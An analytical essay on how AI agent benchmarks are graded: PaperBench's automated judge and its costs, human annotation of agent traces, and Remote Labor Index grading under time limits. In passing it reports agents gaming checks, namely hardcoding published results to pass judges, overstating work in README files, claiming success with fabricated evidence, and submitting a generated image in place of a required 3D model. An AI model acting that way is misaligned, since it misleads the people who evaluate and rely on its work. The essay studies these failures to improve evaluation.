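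Experts can also check failures after automated grading. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of original physics research, where the agent has no paper to replicate. Test scripts and an automated judge graded 4,364 runs. The physicists who wrote the tasks then examined the 168 runs by one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a second group of physicists checked their reports. They found nine runs that had failed only because of grading errors. Correcting these raised the model's pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. The physicists could not correct the other models' pass rates because they had read only 4% of the runs.

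## PaperBench's automated judge and how it was checked against experts

Grading PaperBench's main experiment by hand, at 12 hours per submission, would have cost $432,000. Starace and colleagues automated the grading for this reason, and they consider the benchmark impractical without automation. They wrote a judge called SimpleJudge and built a small test set, JudgeEval, to compare its verdicts with those of experts. The results date from early 2025, and OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, so the figures show how good one judge was at the time but are weak evidence about current ones.

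### How SimpleJudge grades a submission

SimpleJudge grades every leaf criterion separately:

1. It filters the submission by file type. For Code Development and Execution criteria, it keeps source code, documentation and configuration files. For Result Match criteria, it keeps documentation and any data files, such as CSV tables, that changed after `reproduce.sh` started.
2. It checks whether these files fit into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. If they don't, the model gets a list of the file names and ranks them by relevance to the criterion. The judge then adds up to ten files in that order until the window is nearly full.
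3. The model receives a prompt with the paper, the addendum, the selected files, the criterion, and the criteria that come before it or directly above it in the tree. For Execution and Result Match, the prompt also includes the log.
4. The model describes what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that description, and answers 0 or 1.
5. GPT-4o extracts the score and a short explanation from the answer, and flags answers that have no valid score.
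6. A program calculates the weighted averages up the tree, which gives the submission's overall score.

File selection is a weak point of SimpleJudge. The prompt states that the model has all the files and should treat anything missing as a failure. For a large submission, the model doesn't have all the files, and the judge may have left out the decisive one based on its name. This mistake can turn a pass into a fail, and SimpleJudge can't go back and open another file. File selection can make a large difference. In DevAI, selecting the relevant files raised the agent judge's agreement with the experts from 82% to 90%.

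Grading each criterion separately prevents one wrong verdict from causing another, which was a problem with the memory component that Zhuge and colleagues dropped from their judge. But it also lets SimpleJudge pass a result while failing the code that should have produced it, because the rubric doesn't specify which criteria depend on which. Starace and colleagues suggest adding these dependencies to future rubrics.

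This gap could matter if an agent cheats. Result Match prompts don't include the source code, so a program that just writes the paper's published numbers into a table might pass. The submission would fail the code criteria but keep its points for the results. The team says it can't rule out loopholes and would like others to test judges with deliberately deceptive submissions.

People still check whether agents cheated by using banned web pages, such as the original authors' code repository. A program searches the agents' logs for the banned addresses, and a person reviews the matches. The team disqualified 10 of its 646 runs after these checks.

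### The cost of $66 per submission

With o3-mini as the model, SimpleJudge used about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per paper. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) PaperBench doesn't print the prices, but OpenAI's list price for o3-mini at the time was $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens:

> 50 × $1.10 + 2 × $4.40 = $55.00 + $8.80 = $63.80

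This is close to the reported $66, and rounding in the token counts could explain the difference. According to a footnote in the paper, the estimate uses o1's price, which is probably a slip. At o1's price of $15 and $60, the same tokens would have cost $870.

Input tokens account for 86% of the cost because the judge sends the paper and the selected files again for every criterion. For an average rubric of 416 criteria, each verdict uses about 120,000 input tokens and costs about 16 cents. DevAI's agent judge cost about 3 cents per verdict, but it read much smaller programs and no research paper.

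Grading one model's 60 submissions costs $3,960 with o3-mini, compared with at least $72,000 for experts. Using o1 as the judge, at a reported $830 per submission, would cost $49,800, or 69% of the lowest human estimate. Most of the saving with o3-mini therefore comes from using a cheaper model.

### The JudgeEval results

JudgeEval consists of partial replications of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from a separate development set. The team graded each replication by hand against the paper's full rubric and used the grades as gold labels. The table shows how well each model did as the judge, averaged over the papers.

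| Judge model | Accuracy | F1, all criteria | F1, Code Development | F1, Execution | F1, Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
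| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

PaperBench used o3-mini as the judge for its main results, which was the right choice because it did about as well as o1 at 8% of the cost and was both better and cheaper than GPT-4o. The comparison covered only five papers and gave no margins of error, so the 0.01 difference between o1 and o3-mini doesn't show that either is better.

With an accuracy of 0.83, the judge disagreed with the expert on about one verdict in six, or about 71 of the 416 criteria in an average rubric. The effect on the overall score is probably smaller, because wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out. But PaperBench compares the judge's overall score with the expert's for only one submission, so the typical error in a score is unknown.

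o3-mini has its lowest F1, 0.72, on Code Development criteria, which take the most judgement to grade. Starace and colleagues consider that score acceptable for tracking progress on these criteria. Only 13 of the 361 leaf criteria for one JudgeEval paper are Result Match, so the F1 of 0.94 for that type may be based on few verdicts.

### The experts' accuracy is an assumption

Starace and colleagues treat the experts' grades as correct and don't report whether a second expert graded the same submissions, so readers can't tell how often two experts would have agreed.

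This makes the 0.83 hard to interpret. o3-mini's true accuracy would be 83% if the experts' labels were perfect. If the labels were right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the judge's, its true accuracy would be about 91%, close to the experts' own, because 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.1 is roughly 0.83. Perfect labels seem unlikely, since DevAI's evaluators individually agreed with their consensus on 76% to 93% of requirements.

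PaperBench says its judge is less accurate than an expert. That may well have been true in 2025, but JudgeEval can't show it without a second round of grading. At PaperBench's estimate of 12 hours per submission, that round would have taken at least 60 hours, or $6,000. The expense would have been justified, since the judge replaced hundreds of thousands of dollars of expert work.

### From JudgeEval to agents' submissions

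People probably wrote the replications in JudgeEval. PaperBench describes them as either new or modified from the original authors' code, and doesn't mention any by the agents that SimpleJudge later graded. Agents' submissions may be harder to grade. PaperBench asks agents to describe what they achieved in a README file, and the judge's prompts include the submission's documentation for every type of criterion, so an agent that overstates its work could mislead the judge. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a later benchmark covering 12 research areas, tries to avoid this problem by scoring the evidence from a clean rerun instead of the agent's claims.

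JudgeEval's submissions also seem to have been much more successful than those in the original experiments, where no agent scored above 1.4% on Result Match. The random baseline's F1 depends on how many criteria truly pass, and it was 0.46. If only 1.4% of the gold labels had been passes, it would have been about 0.03, or about 0.35 if the team averaged the F1 scores for passes and fails.

A judge's F1 can change a lot when few criteria deserve a pass. A hypothetical judge might pass 90% of the criteria that deserve it and 10% of those that don't. If half the criteria deserve a pass, 90% of the judge's passes are correct, but that share falls to about 32% if only 5% deserve one.

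This problem is limited for Execution and Result Match because the judge awarded agents almost no points there, so it can't have awarded many by mistake. The risk is greater for Code Development, where agents earned most of their points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main experiment, scored 35.4% on Code Development, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. Its overall score of 21.0% therefore depended mainly on the category that the judge graded least accurately.

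I would still trust the broad ranking: Claude's lead over o1, at 13.2%, was nearly eight points.

### Cheaper grading with pruned rubrics

Most of the cost comes from repeating the same material in every prompt, so asking for fewer verdicts should save money. Starace and colleagues tried this by "pruning" the rubrics. They merged each branch below a chosen depth in the tree into a single item that contains the text of all the criteria under it. The judge then scores the whole item between 0 and 1.

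Pruning at depth 3 cut grading costs tenfold, which would bring the average from $66 to about $7. The team attributes the saving to fewer output tokens, but output was only about 14% of the cost, so most of the saving must come from sending fewer prompts.

The published evidence for pruning comes from a single submission, an attempt at the paper with 361 criteria. Its overall score with pruning at depth 3 was close to its score without pruning. This is weak evidence even for that submission, because a pruned judge can get the total right while misjudging the parts. The team also saw unsatisfactory results in other cases and describes the method as experimental.

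*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its automated auditor reviewed 23 research papers repackaged for AI agents and, in 17 of them, rounded its overall grade up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. It also flagged one type of planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the relevant score as far as its rubric required. The paper recommends having models produce findings and a program calculate the grade from them. SimpleJudge does roughly this with leaf criteria, though pruning partly undoes this separation.

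### PaperBench Code-Dev and its scores

PaperBench Code-Dev, the code-only version, costs about $10 per paper to grade, 85% less than the full benchmark, even though it keeps 44% of the criteria. This may be because the Execution criteria it drops need longer prompts, which include the log.

Code-Dev also needs no GPU. Starace and colleagues expect that agents could finish in half the time, which would cut the API cost of running o1 on all 20 papers from $8,000 to $4,000. The disadvantage is that every point depends on the type of verdict on which o3-mini had an F1 of 0.72.

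This affects how to read some of the high scores that researchers have reported since. *DeepCode* (2025), which introduces a system for turning papers into code, reports a score of 73.5% on the full set of papers. On a subset of three papers, the system scored 75.9%, ahead of 72.4% for the best human attempts. But the human figure comes from PaperBench and covers only Code Development; on all criteria, the human participants scored 41.4%. The comparison therefore concerns writing code that looks correct, and doesn't show that DeepCode replicates results better than people do. Its lead of 3.5 points is also smaller than the reported uncertainty of ±4.5 points, even before allowing for errors by the judge.

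DeepCode's lead over PaperCoder, an earlier system that scored 51.1%, is much more convincing. *Paper2Code* (2025), which introduced PaperCoder, had people rank code repositories for its own benchmark but used a language model to grade its Code-Dev submissions.

### Judges after 2025

No later study appears to have tested newer models on JudgeEval or had people re-grade agents' PaperBench submissions, so SimpleJudge's error rate on those submissions is still unknown.

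One obstacle to changing the judge is that new scores would be hard to compare with old ones. The UK government's Inspect Evals collection includes an unfinished port of PaperBench, last updated in December 2025. Its instructions still use o3-mini as the example judge and advise using the same judge for all the agents in a comparison. This advice is sensible, since the verdicts of GPT-4o and GPT-5 correlated at only 0.403 in *ReplicatorBench*. The researchers in that study kept the older GPT-4o as their main judge.

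A team that has kept its old submissions can avoid the problem by grading them again. Re-grading all 360 submissions from PaperBench's main experiment at $66 each would cost $23,760, which is a lot for a correction but far less than paying experts to grade them once.

Newer judges have done well on other benchmarks. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, uses OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to grade narrowly worded criteria. Annotators graded a sample of the same items without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge matched their consensus on 250 of 278 items (89.9%). Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two graders, was 0.75. The judge's fails were less reliable than its passes. The annotators overturned 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. The gain over SimpleJudge's 83% can't simply be credited to the newer model, because these tasks are very different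 from research replication.

In a study closer to PaperBench, Falck and colleagues tested a coding agent running GPT-5.5 as a judge of replication attempts. Its rankings correlated better with the human experts' rankings when it had a separate rubric for each task than when it used one general prompt for all of them, so rubrics evidently still helped a much newer model. With rubrics, the judge was also more consistent than the experts, but it disagreed with them on several tasks.

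Inconsistent grading affects PaperBench less than some other benchmarks because PaperBench averages over hundreds of criteria. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, a submission passes only if it meets every relevant criterion, so one changed verdict can reverse the outcome. With 20 criteria and a 1% chance of an error on each, there is an 18% chance of at least one error. To see how often verdicts changed, *Into the Unknown* had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times.

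Other projects make the judge's work easier for people to check. In *SA-Bench* (2026), which also grades code written from papers, the judge scores each claim on a five-level scale and cites the files and lines behind its score. Human checkers then don't have to search for the right file, though the judge's verdict can still be wrong.

Coarser grading also shortens human checks. For *AutoReproduce* (2025), five students graded generated code with the help of the official implementation and a model-written summary of the paper. They gave each implementation three scores, for the method, the parameters and the experiment pipeline. This took 15 to 25 minutes, compared with an estimated 5.3 hours for an average Code-Dev submission. Three scores can't replace a detailed rubric, but they could show whether a judge's overall scores are badly wrong.

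## Reading agent traces step by step

DevAI and PaperBench mostly grade the files that an agent leaves behind. These files can show that a run failed, but often not where it went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23, when git reported that there was no repository. Across the 1,184 failed runs in the study, the decisive mistake came at a median of step 7, and the first sign of it at a median of around step 16.

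Agents can also reach a correct answer through bad work. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which a team of agents correctly named an actor but wasted eight search cycles along the way. One agent then confirmed that the man was an actor, although its own reasoning described a software engineer. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs, though the agents recovered from them. They also found that the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of the failed runs.

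Sometimes an agent fails because the task has an ambiguous specification or a broken environment. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates these defects from the agent's errors, and its annotators agreed closely on a software benchmark (a chance-corrected kappa of 0.929).

### Two datasets with published hours

Who&When is a set of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. For each log, three experts named the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Nobody reruns the agents to check this, so the annotator has to retrace what the agents were doing and judge whether correcting a step would have led to success.

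The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, a total of 84.3 hours, or about 27 expert-minutes per log. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled through a consensus procedure. According to step counts in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), 126 of the logs average 9 steps and the other 58 average 52. The experts therefore averaged about 74 seconds per step.

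For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set out to record every error in a trace, not only the decisive one. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging read 148 traces. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, and the rest from SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. The traces contain 1,987 spans, which are logged units such as a model call or a tool call. The annotators marked 841 errors in 575 of these spans. They recorded each error's location, category, evidence, description and impact, and rated each trace overall on four five-point scales.

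A GAIA trace took 30 minutes to annotate and a SWE-bench trace 40. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds, which brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. (These totals imply 20 minutes per round.)

| Dataset | Steps or spans per trace | Expert time per trace | Expert time per step or span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 22 | 27 minutes | 74 seconds |
| TRAIL, GAIA, annotation only | 8 | 30 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
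| TRAIL, GAIA, with verification | 8 | 110 minutes | 13 minutes |
| TRAIL, SWE-bench, annotation only | 33 | 40 minutes | 74 seconds |
| TRAIL, SWE-bench, with verification | 33 | 120 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

The two 74-second figures are probably a coincidence, since a Who&When step is a message between agents and the annotators were looking for different things. Still, 74 seconds per step is a usable rough rate for one careful pass through a trace.

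Annotating all 148 traces took about 80 hours, and the whole process took nearly 280. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per trace, which is $19 to $25 an hour, or under $1,900 for the dataset. At $100 an hour, the 280 hours would cost $28,000.

Even half an hour isn't enough to read a full trace. A raw GAIA trace averages about 287,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. Much of that text is probably repetition and metadata, but the annotators must have skimmed some of the rest. They also didn't check anything outside the trace, such as whether a web page supported the agent's claim. Deshpande and colleagues note that such checks would have taken longer.

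### Mistakes in TRAIL's labels

TRAIL reports high agreement among annotators, based on how often reviewers changed existing labels. Reviewers went through 63 traces and changed the labels of 5.6% of the spans in the SWE-bench traces and 5.3% in the GAIA traces. A low revision rate is weaker evidence of agreement than two independent sets of labels, because a reviewer who accepts every label produces a revision rate of zero.

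The rate also looks low partly because most spans contain no errors. The reviewers changed about 62 of 1,141 spans. If 29% of those spans contained errors, as in the full dataset, and every change was to one of them, the reviewers changed nearly a fifth of the spans with errors.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, found three kinds of problem in the labels:

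- **Inconsistent locations.** In one trace, a model repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators blamed the tool call in steps 4 and 5 and the model call in steps 6 and 7, although the cause was the same.
- **Overlapping categories.** One agent skipped a search it was supposed to make. The annotators recorded this as both "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance", so a single mistake counts twice among the 841 errors.
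- **A label that the trace contradicts.** An annotator accused an agent of repeating a web search with an empty query. The agent had in fact searched twice with real queries, and it had simplified the second one because an error message told it to. The annotator's category was "Resource Abuse", which also accounted for a third of the reviewers' changes to SWE-bench traces.

These examples are convincing, but they don't show how common the problems are. The critics also have a commercial interest, since they work for Deepchecks, which tests its own evaluation tool on the same labels and reports much better results than any competitor. The annotators had marked about 82% of the spans that the tool flagged in GAIA traces and 86% of those it flagged in SWE-bench traces. It would be hard for the tool to agree with the annotators this often if they had placed errors very inconsistently.

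### Agreement on individual steps

Independent labels give a better idea of how hard the job is. Qi and colleagues took 50 failed runs from Who&When and another dataset and had three trained annotators inspect every step. They could mark a step as wrong only if it conflicted with something explicit, such as a task constraint or an earlier observation, and they had to cite the evidence.

Even with these rules, Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for three or more graders, was only 0.538. The annotators then judged whether each error that had not decided the outcome was repaired by the agent, persisted, or never mattered. Kappa for these judgments was lower, at 0.378.

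The researchers kept only errors that all three annotators had marked, which left 381, or 7.6 per run. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but excludes some real errors. If each annotator independently caught 90% of the real errors, only 73% would be caught by all three.

Only one error per run counts as critical. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331 errors. Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 had no further effect. An annotator who stops reading at the first mistake will therefore often blame the wrong step. Reading backwards from the failure can also mislead, because the last visible mistake may only be a consequence of an earlier one.

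For *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) themselves labelled 3,326 coding-agent runs. For each failed run, annotators started at the failing test, found the step that produced the error, and looked for the earlier decision that led to it. They stopped when the earlier steps contained no error or were unrelated to the failure. Each annotator labelled all the runs of a given task, with the reference solution and access to the environment, so they had to learn the task only once.

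Two people independently labelled a random 15% of these runs, about 500, and agreed on the critical step with a kappa of 0.73. Only one person labelled each of the remaining runs. Annotators marked ambiguous steps as incorrect by default, whereas Qi and colleagues counted disputed steps as correct, so the two projects' error counts are not comparable.

Neither team, in describing its annotation, reports how many hours it took. The CodeTracer runs averaged about 33 steps, which would make roughly 110,000 in total. Reading every step once, at 74 seconds each, would take over 2,000 hours. The real figure may be much lower, because many steps need only a label for the stage of work, such as "patching" or "verification", and familiarity with the task should speed up the rest.

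### Labels drafted by a model

Zhao and colleagues' study of command-line agents covers 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps. At 74 seconds per step, reading every step once would take about 1,300 hours. Two readings would take about 2,600 hours and cost $260,000 at $100 an hour. The team considered fully manual annotation too expensive, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels and cite evidence for them. Two people then reviewed each complete trace, checked the evidence and finalised the labels.

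Models are poor at doing the whole job alone, though that would save even more expert time. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to find the critical step in failed runs. On long coding runs, which averaged 120 steps, the best models matched the human label 17% of the time, and the team's own multi-stage system matched it 24% of the time. On customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, the best model and the system both reached about 53%.

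With drafts from Opus, the two annotators in the command-line study reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 on the failed runs, depending on the label. CodeTracer's annotators, who apparently worked without drafts, reached 0.73. The higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labels are better, because the annotators in the two studies answered partly different questions, and annotators who start from the same draft can agree by both accepting its errors.

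To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model drafts labels for 100 failed runs and picks the wrong step in 20. Two annotators accept all the correct drafts, and each independently corrects half of the wrong ones.

| | Same draft | No draft |
|---|---|---|
| Runs each annotator labels correctly | 90 | 90 |
| Runs on which the two agree | 90 | about 81 |
| Agreed labels that are wrong | 5 | almost none |

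In the right-hand column, the annotators are just as accurate but make independent mistakes. Because a trace has many steps, they will rarely choose the same wrong one, so nearly every mistake shows up as a disagreement they can discuss. With the shared draft, agreement is nine points higher, but five wrong labels remain because nobody has a reason to recheck them. If the annotators accepted every draft without reading it, they would agree on all 100 runs and 20 labels would be wrong.

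Qi and colleagues provide some data on this risk. For a separate benchmark of 486 failed runs, they showed annotators the critical step proposed by each of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Three people labelled each run, and the majority label was used. Kappa was 0.91 on the customer-service runs and 0.67 on the coding runs.

The 0.67 figure overstates how often the annotators agreed. The team started with 110 coding runs and dropped the 24 on which no two annotators chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the remaining 86 runs, but only 52% of the time across all 110.

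The researchers compared each model's proposals with the final labels to check whether the drafts had swayed the annotators. Agreement ranged from 53% to 77% on the customer-service runs and from 31% to 56% on the coding runs. So the annotators didn't simply copy one model, but they may still have picked the most plausible of three proposals instead of working out their own answer.

GPT-5.4's results show why this is hard to settle. Its proposals matched 56% of the final labels on the coding runs, but when the researchers later tested the same model on those runs, it matched only 10%. The model had the task's full specification and the details of the failing tests when it made the proposals, but not in the later test. That information probably explains much of the difference, but some of it could come from annotators following the proposals.

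Agreement between two models cannot replace a human check. Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 between two models that labelled the same traces, but this is based on only 22 answers, and the models may make the same mistakes. Their annotation tool records whether each answer came from a person or a model. A team could use such records to report how often annotators changed the model's draft, though a low rate could mean either good drafts or careless reading.

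A direct test would be to have annotators label a random sample of traces without ever seeing the draft, then compare their labels with the finished ones. Neither draft-based study mentions such a sample in its description of the procedure. Failed runs in the command-line study average 42 steps, so at 74 seconds per step, one person could label 100 of them from scratch in about 86 hours. A team could also plant errors in some drafts and count how many the annotators catch, which would add almost no reading time.

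## Remote Labor Index: grading under a 20-minute limit

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of freelance projects, asks graders to reach a verdict within 20 minutes on projects that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. The graders look only at the finished files, while annotating a trace can take half an hour or more because the annotator has to follow the agent's steps.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each has a brief, input files and a human deliverable, the finished work of the professional who did the job. One brief asks for five short 3D animations that show off a pair of earbuds, and another asks for a browser game in which players merge falling objects.

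### Verdicts and comparisons

A grader reads the brief, looks through the human deliverable and compares the agent's submission with it. The grader judges whether a reasonable client would accept the submission as the commissioned work, marks it as worse than, as good as, or better than the human deliverable, and writes a short justification. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the submission is at least as good as the human deliverable. To compare two agents, the grader sees a submission from each and decides which is closer to acceptable and which has the higher quality. These votes determine the agents' Elo ratings.

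| | Verdict on one submission | Comparison of two submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Review time limit | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average time taken | 11.4 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| Graders per item | 3 | 2, plus a third to break ties |
| Agreement between graders | 94.4% | 56.9% |

The limits are soft, and a few reviews ran over. Mazeika and colleagues chose the limits after finding in preliminary testing that these were long enough for nearly all projects.

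Graders give one overall verdict instead of scoring against a rubric. The team tried rubrics first and found that a submission could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. One verdict is also much quicker to give than the hundreds that PaperBench needs. A web-based viewer saves more time by displaying dozens of file formats, so graders don't have to open each file in its own application. The team excluded work that the viewer can't display, and work such as search-engine optimisation, where the results take time to appear. These exclusions are part of the reason the time limit can be short.

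### Review time as a share of working time

The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours, or 1,734 minutes:

> one grader: 11.4 ÷ 1,734 = 0.66% of the working time
>
> three graders: 34.2 ÷ 1,734 = 2.0% of the working time

The shares are 1.7% and 5.0% when measured against the median project of 11.5 hours. These figures are rough because the professionals reported their own hours, often rounded, and only for 84% of the projects. By contrast, PaperBench's lowest estimate is 12 hours of grading for work that would take an expert at least several days.

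The 20-minute limit is the same for every project, so large projects get much less scrutiny relative to their size. Twenty minutes is 17% of the working time on a two-hour project and 0.3% on a 100-hour one.

Grading one agent's 240 submissions three times each takes 137 hours at the average pace and costs $13,680 at $100 an hour. If every review used the full 20 minutes, the total would be 240 hours. "Remote Labor Index" mentions two to three reviews per item in one place and three in another, so the real totals may be lower. The graders were a mix of trained workers and subject experts, so $100 an hour may be too high for some of them. The freelancers earned an average of $632.60 per project, or about $22 an hour, and at that wage the grading would cost about $3,000.

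Grading cost far more than running the agents. An agent's submission cost an average of $2.34 to produce, while 34 minutes of grading costs $57 at the higher rate and about $12.50 at the lower one.

### Why rejecting bad work is quick

A grader can reject a submission after finding one serious flaw, but has to check everything before accepting it. Graders are therefore instructed to stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable.

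When RLI launched, such flaws were common and easy to see in less than 20 minutes. Graders found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. (A submission can have more than one.) One agent delivered an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes. Others drew child-like pictures out of basic shapes, or a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

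The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% (6 of 240 projects). Nearly all the reviews were therefore rejections, so the 11.4-minute average is weak evidence of how long it takes to confirm that a submission is good. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to take longer as submissions improve. They also expect agreement to fall, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

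### 94.4% agreement when almost everything fails

Graders agreed on 94.4% of verdicts, but this is less impressive than it looks because nearly every submission failed. The paper doesn't report how often individual graders passed a submission. If two graders disagree on 5.6% of items, their pass rates must average at least 2.8%, so 4% is a plausible guess. At that rate, chance alone would produce 92.3% agreement, and alpha would be only about 0.27. Reaching the usual minimum of 0.67 with the same agreement would require a pass rate of about 9%, nearly four times the best agent's score.

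Most of the verdicts were probably correct rejections of obviously bad work, so a low alpha doesn't mean that they were wrong. But the agreement rate can't show whether graders recognise acceptable work.

The team's own audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every submission that graders had passed. Two team members also reviewed submissions from 50 randomly chosen projects, looking for good work that graders had rejected, and found none. This puts the share of wrong rejections below 5.8% with 95% confidence. That limit is more than twice the top score of 2.5%, so the sample is too small to rule out that graders missed as much acceptable work as they found.

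Graders agreed much less often on comparisons. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time. With three possible answers, chance alone would give about 33%, so the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.36. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, and in the other disagreements one of them called a tie. Since the Elo ratings average many such votes, they can still rank agents reasonably well.

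### Higher scores and flaws that are harder to see

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update, reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites later comparisons, published by Anthropic in November, with higher rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

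Higher scores should lengthen the average review even if nothing else changes. The table below uses assumed times of 10 minutes for a rejection, which fits the launch data, and 45 minutes for a proper check of acceptable work, which is invented.

| Automation rate | Submissions that pass, out of 240 | Average review without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6 | 10.9 minutes |
| 15.8% | 38 | 15.5 minutes |
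| 41.3% | 99 | 24.5 minutes |

On these assumptions, the average review of the newest model's work would already exceed the 20-minute limit.

Rejecting submissions is probably getting slower too. In the update, Fable 5's engagement ring design is much better than earlier attempts, and only a closer look shows that the prongs are crude. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, although the brief called for a render of a 3D model. The actual model was malformed and untextured. A grader who looks only at the picture might accept it, so graders have to open the 3D file to catch the fake.

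In the newer tests, a second agent acts as a critic, which may also remove the flaws that made rejection easy. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends them back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. An agent with a critic is less likely to submit an empty file or an 8-second video, so the mistakes that reach human graders are mainly those the critic missed.

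There is no public data on whether graders are taking longer. The Center for AI Safety says the benchmark is becoming more expensive to score but gives no review times. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, says manual grading is time-consuming and expensive, making it hard to test new agents often. It still quotes the 94.4% agreement from the launch, when hardly anything passed. If each review took an hour, three graders would together need 720 hours per agent, the same as the lowest estimate for grading one model on PaperBench.

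Running the agents has also become more expensive. A submission cost an average of $2.34 to produce at launch, and the spending cap is now $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If an agent uses most of that budget, its submission can cost as much to produce as to grade.

### An automated judge that passes too much

The Center also tried to replace the graders with an agent that opens both sets of files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the work. The agent's overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, but this isn't evidence of accuracy because the team tuned the agent's threshold to produce that match.

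The judge passed far too many submissions from two newer models. Out of 240 projects, it passed 43 of GPT-5.5's submissions (17.9%), while the human graders passed 15 (6.3%). For Opus 4.8, it passed 45 (18.8%) and the humans passed 20 (8.3%). The humans therefore rejected at least 28 of the GPT-5.5 submissions that the judge passed, and at least 25 of the Opus 4.8 submissions.

The judge ranked the models much as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and the Center considers it useful for tracking relative progress. The Center attributes the judge's errors to its poor skills with professional software, which would keep it from noticing a fake like the bathroom picture. The human time limit is unlikely to explain the gap between the human and judge scores, because graders who ran out of time would mostly pass work they should have rejected, which would bring their scores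 closer to the judge's.

### How a time limit can raise scores

A grader who has found no serious flaw after 20 minutes will probably accept the submission, so a short limit mostly produces false passes when the remaining flaws are hard to find. Rushed graders can also reject good work, for example by overlooking a file.

In a hypothetical set of 240 submissions, 40 are acceptable and 200 have one hidden flaw each. If a grader finds the flaw within the 20-minute limit 90% of the time, 20 bad submissions pass, and the measured automation rate is 25% instead of 16.7%. A majority vote of three graders with independent errors would pass only about 6 bad submissions, for a rate of 19%. But voting won't help with a flaw that takes 40 minutes to find, because all three graders will probably miss it.

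Rechecking every pass is a good remedy because these errors end up among the passes. Mazeika and colleagues could do it because there were so few passes. At a pass rate of 41.3%, each agent would have 99, and spending one extra hour on each would add 99 hours to the 137 spent on ordinary grading. That is still far fewer hours than giving three graders an hour for every submission would take. The Center didn't say in its update whether the audits have continued.

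The fixed limit may also affect another finding in the update. The Center grouped projects by how long they took professionals and found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. It concludes that a project's length is a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI. That may be right, but graders could also be missing more flaws in larger submissions, which would hide a real decline in success rates. Longer reviews of the largest projects would help distinguish between these explanations.

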